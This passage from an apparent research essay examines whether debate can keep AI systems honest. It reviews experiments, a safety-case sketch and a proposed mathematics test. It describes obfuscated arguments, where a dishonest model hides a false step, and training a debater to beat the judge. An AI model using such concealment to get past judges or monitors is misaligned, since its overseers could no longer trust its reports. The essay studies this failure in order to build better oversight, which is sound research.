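Guan and Hou call the failure structural and attribute it to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, but their evidence doesn't rule out that the models were too small. Most of the work used models with 1 billion parameters, and a run with an 8-billion-parameter model took four days for 120 rounds of training. They acknowledge that they kept the trees shallow, built no test set of arguments with hidden flaws and didn't measure obfuscation. The result is discouraging for training this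 protocol with little compute. It provides almost no evidence about how often capable debaters hide flaws, because a prover that can't split a claim coherently also can't hide a flaw in the pieces.

### What mathematics has shown so far

Proofs should give better evidence, because a proof checker can establish which argument is wrong without relying on anyone's opinion. Most debate experiments in mathematics instead compare final answers, and a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

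The follow-up post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the machine-generated labels marking which answers were correct were often wrong. The researchers corrected the labels for one collection of olympiad problems and abandoned three other data sets. When a label is wrong, the experiment counts the honest debater as dishonest, so a flaw that nobody can find in that debater's argument may not exist.

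The 2026 formalization projects provide only anecdotal evidence on whether a second model can find an error in AI-written mathematics. Reviewing agents caught several false statements in the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, but the agent in the statistical learning theory project missed three. Nobody in these projects was trying to hide errors. The reports also give no rates, so they don't show how often expert or model graders miss an error in an informal AI-written proof, or how often a second model then finds it.

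### An assumption in the case for debate

The UK AI Security Institute treats the missing measurement as a gap in a safety argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before letting an AI agent do safety research inside a company. The agent would work in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours and return a research paper. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest enough that its research paper can't do serious harm.

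Nobody can compare the agent's answers with the truth directly. The sketch therefore compares debate with an imaginary process that expands every argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges examine every branch. Debate should give roughly the same answer with a tiny fraction of the work. Obfuscated arguments would undermine this expectation, because the full process would reach the faulty step and the debate might not.

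Buhl and colleagues accordingly list the absence of obfuscated arguments among their key assumptions. They hoped the prover-estimator protocol would justify this assumption, but the protocol needs stable arguments, and the sketch leaves the space for evidence of stability blank. Their open problems include whether obfuscated arguments "actually emerge as predicted", and they note that most earlier experiments used human debaters, shallow trees and the same collection of stories. They consider the overall argument not that strong with current techniques.

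Pfau's "proof advice" test, in which the debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof uses a particular theorem, addresses the stability half of this gap. Pfau chose the question as a stand-in for research advice, where the issue is which of several valid approaches is sensible. The test is attractive because the textbook provides a known answer to a matter of taste. An experimenter could remove the honest debater's pieces of evidence one at a time and record how often the judge's verdict changes. If it often changed, honest arguments on such questions would be fragile, and the stable protocols would reject many of them.

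The test is less informative about hidden flaws because both debaters can read the answer in the book. The dishonest one is lying about a known fact instead of exploiting something neither side knows. Pfau proposed the test as an idea for a data set and gave no results.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of the debate experiments above measures how often an honest debater knows that a conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. An experiment in mathematics could measure this in five stages.

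1. Researchers choose false statements that have a formal disproof, so there is no doubt about which side is honest.
2. A dishonest debater argues for each statement in 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps. Each step has a formal version and a version in ordinary prose.
3. The researchers use a proof checker to establish which steps are false, and keep the result to themselves.
4. A copy of the same model learns that the conclusion is false and tries to name a false step.
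5. A judge without the checker sees the named step and the reply to it, and picks a winner.

The formal version has to come before the prose, because a model given finished prose might repair the flaw while translating it into Lean, as the software for checking students' proofs sometimes did.

The third stage is difficult because obfuscated arguments rely on propositions whose truth the debaters don't know, and the researchers may not be able to settle them either. Discarding these propositions would remove the hardest cases, but researchers can instead construct cases whose answers they already know. For example, they can multiply two secret 1,024-bit primes and have the dishonest debater claim that none of 1,000 ranges contains a factor. The researchers know which range contains one, and the debaters have no feasible way to find out. An honest debater should do no better than chance on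 these arguments, so they show what complete obfuscation looks like in the data.

If all 1,000 steps of an argument must hold and one is false, a debater that guesses will find the flaw once in 1,000 tries. For arguments that tolerate some errors, the formula of Li and colleagues gives the chance rate as $\rho^{-d}$ for $d$ levels of sensitivity $\rho$. Any success above the chance rate measures the debater's own ability to locate the flaw. The test doesn't need many arguments. If the honest debater fails on all of 59 arguments, its success rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. At a chance rate of 1 in 1,000, guessing would produce three successes in 59 only about 3 times in 100,000.

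The honest debater should make each attempt twice, once with a fixed amount of computing and once with an amount that grows with the argument.

| Success with fixed computing, as arguments get longer | Success with computing that grows with length | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Stays high | Debaters can sense where the flaw is |
| Falls towards chance | Stays high | The flaw takes long to find, but reading every step reveals it |
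| Falls towards chance | Falls towards chance | The arguments are obfuscated |

In the second case, debate would still work for arguments that a debater can read in full. In the third, the judge would need either a proof of every step or a rule against fragile arguments.

Prompting a model to be dishonest is probably too weak a test. Michael and colleagues point out that strategies that defeat debate might appear only under much stronger pressure to win. The dishonest debater should therefore be trained for this task and rewarded whenever its opponent fails to name the flaw. The judge should also see sound arguments of the same length, attacked by a critic who is bluffing, because otherwise it could score well by always siding with the critic. Barnes has argued that judges should be well trained and held to the standard of reaching the right answer very reliably. The human judges' 57.6% beat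 a baseline by a significant margin but would not meet that standard.

Producing and labelling thousands of formal steps would once have taken experts years. The Fermat project shows that AI agents can now do this in days, so the labor involved is no longer a good reason not to run the experiment. The result would still cover only mathematics. Barnes's sense for errors in mechanics did not extend to quantum physics, and success rates may differ just as much between mathematics and medicine, where researchers have no proof checker to identify false steps.
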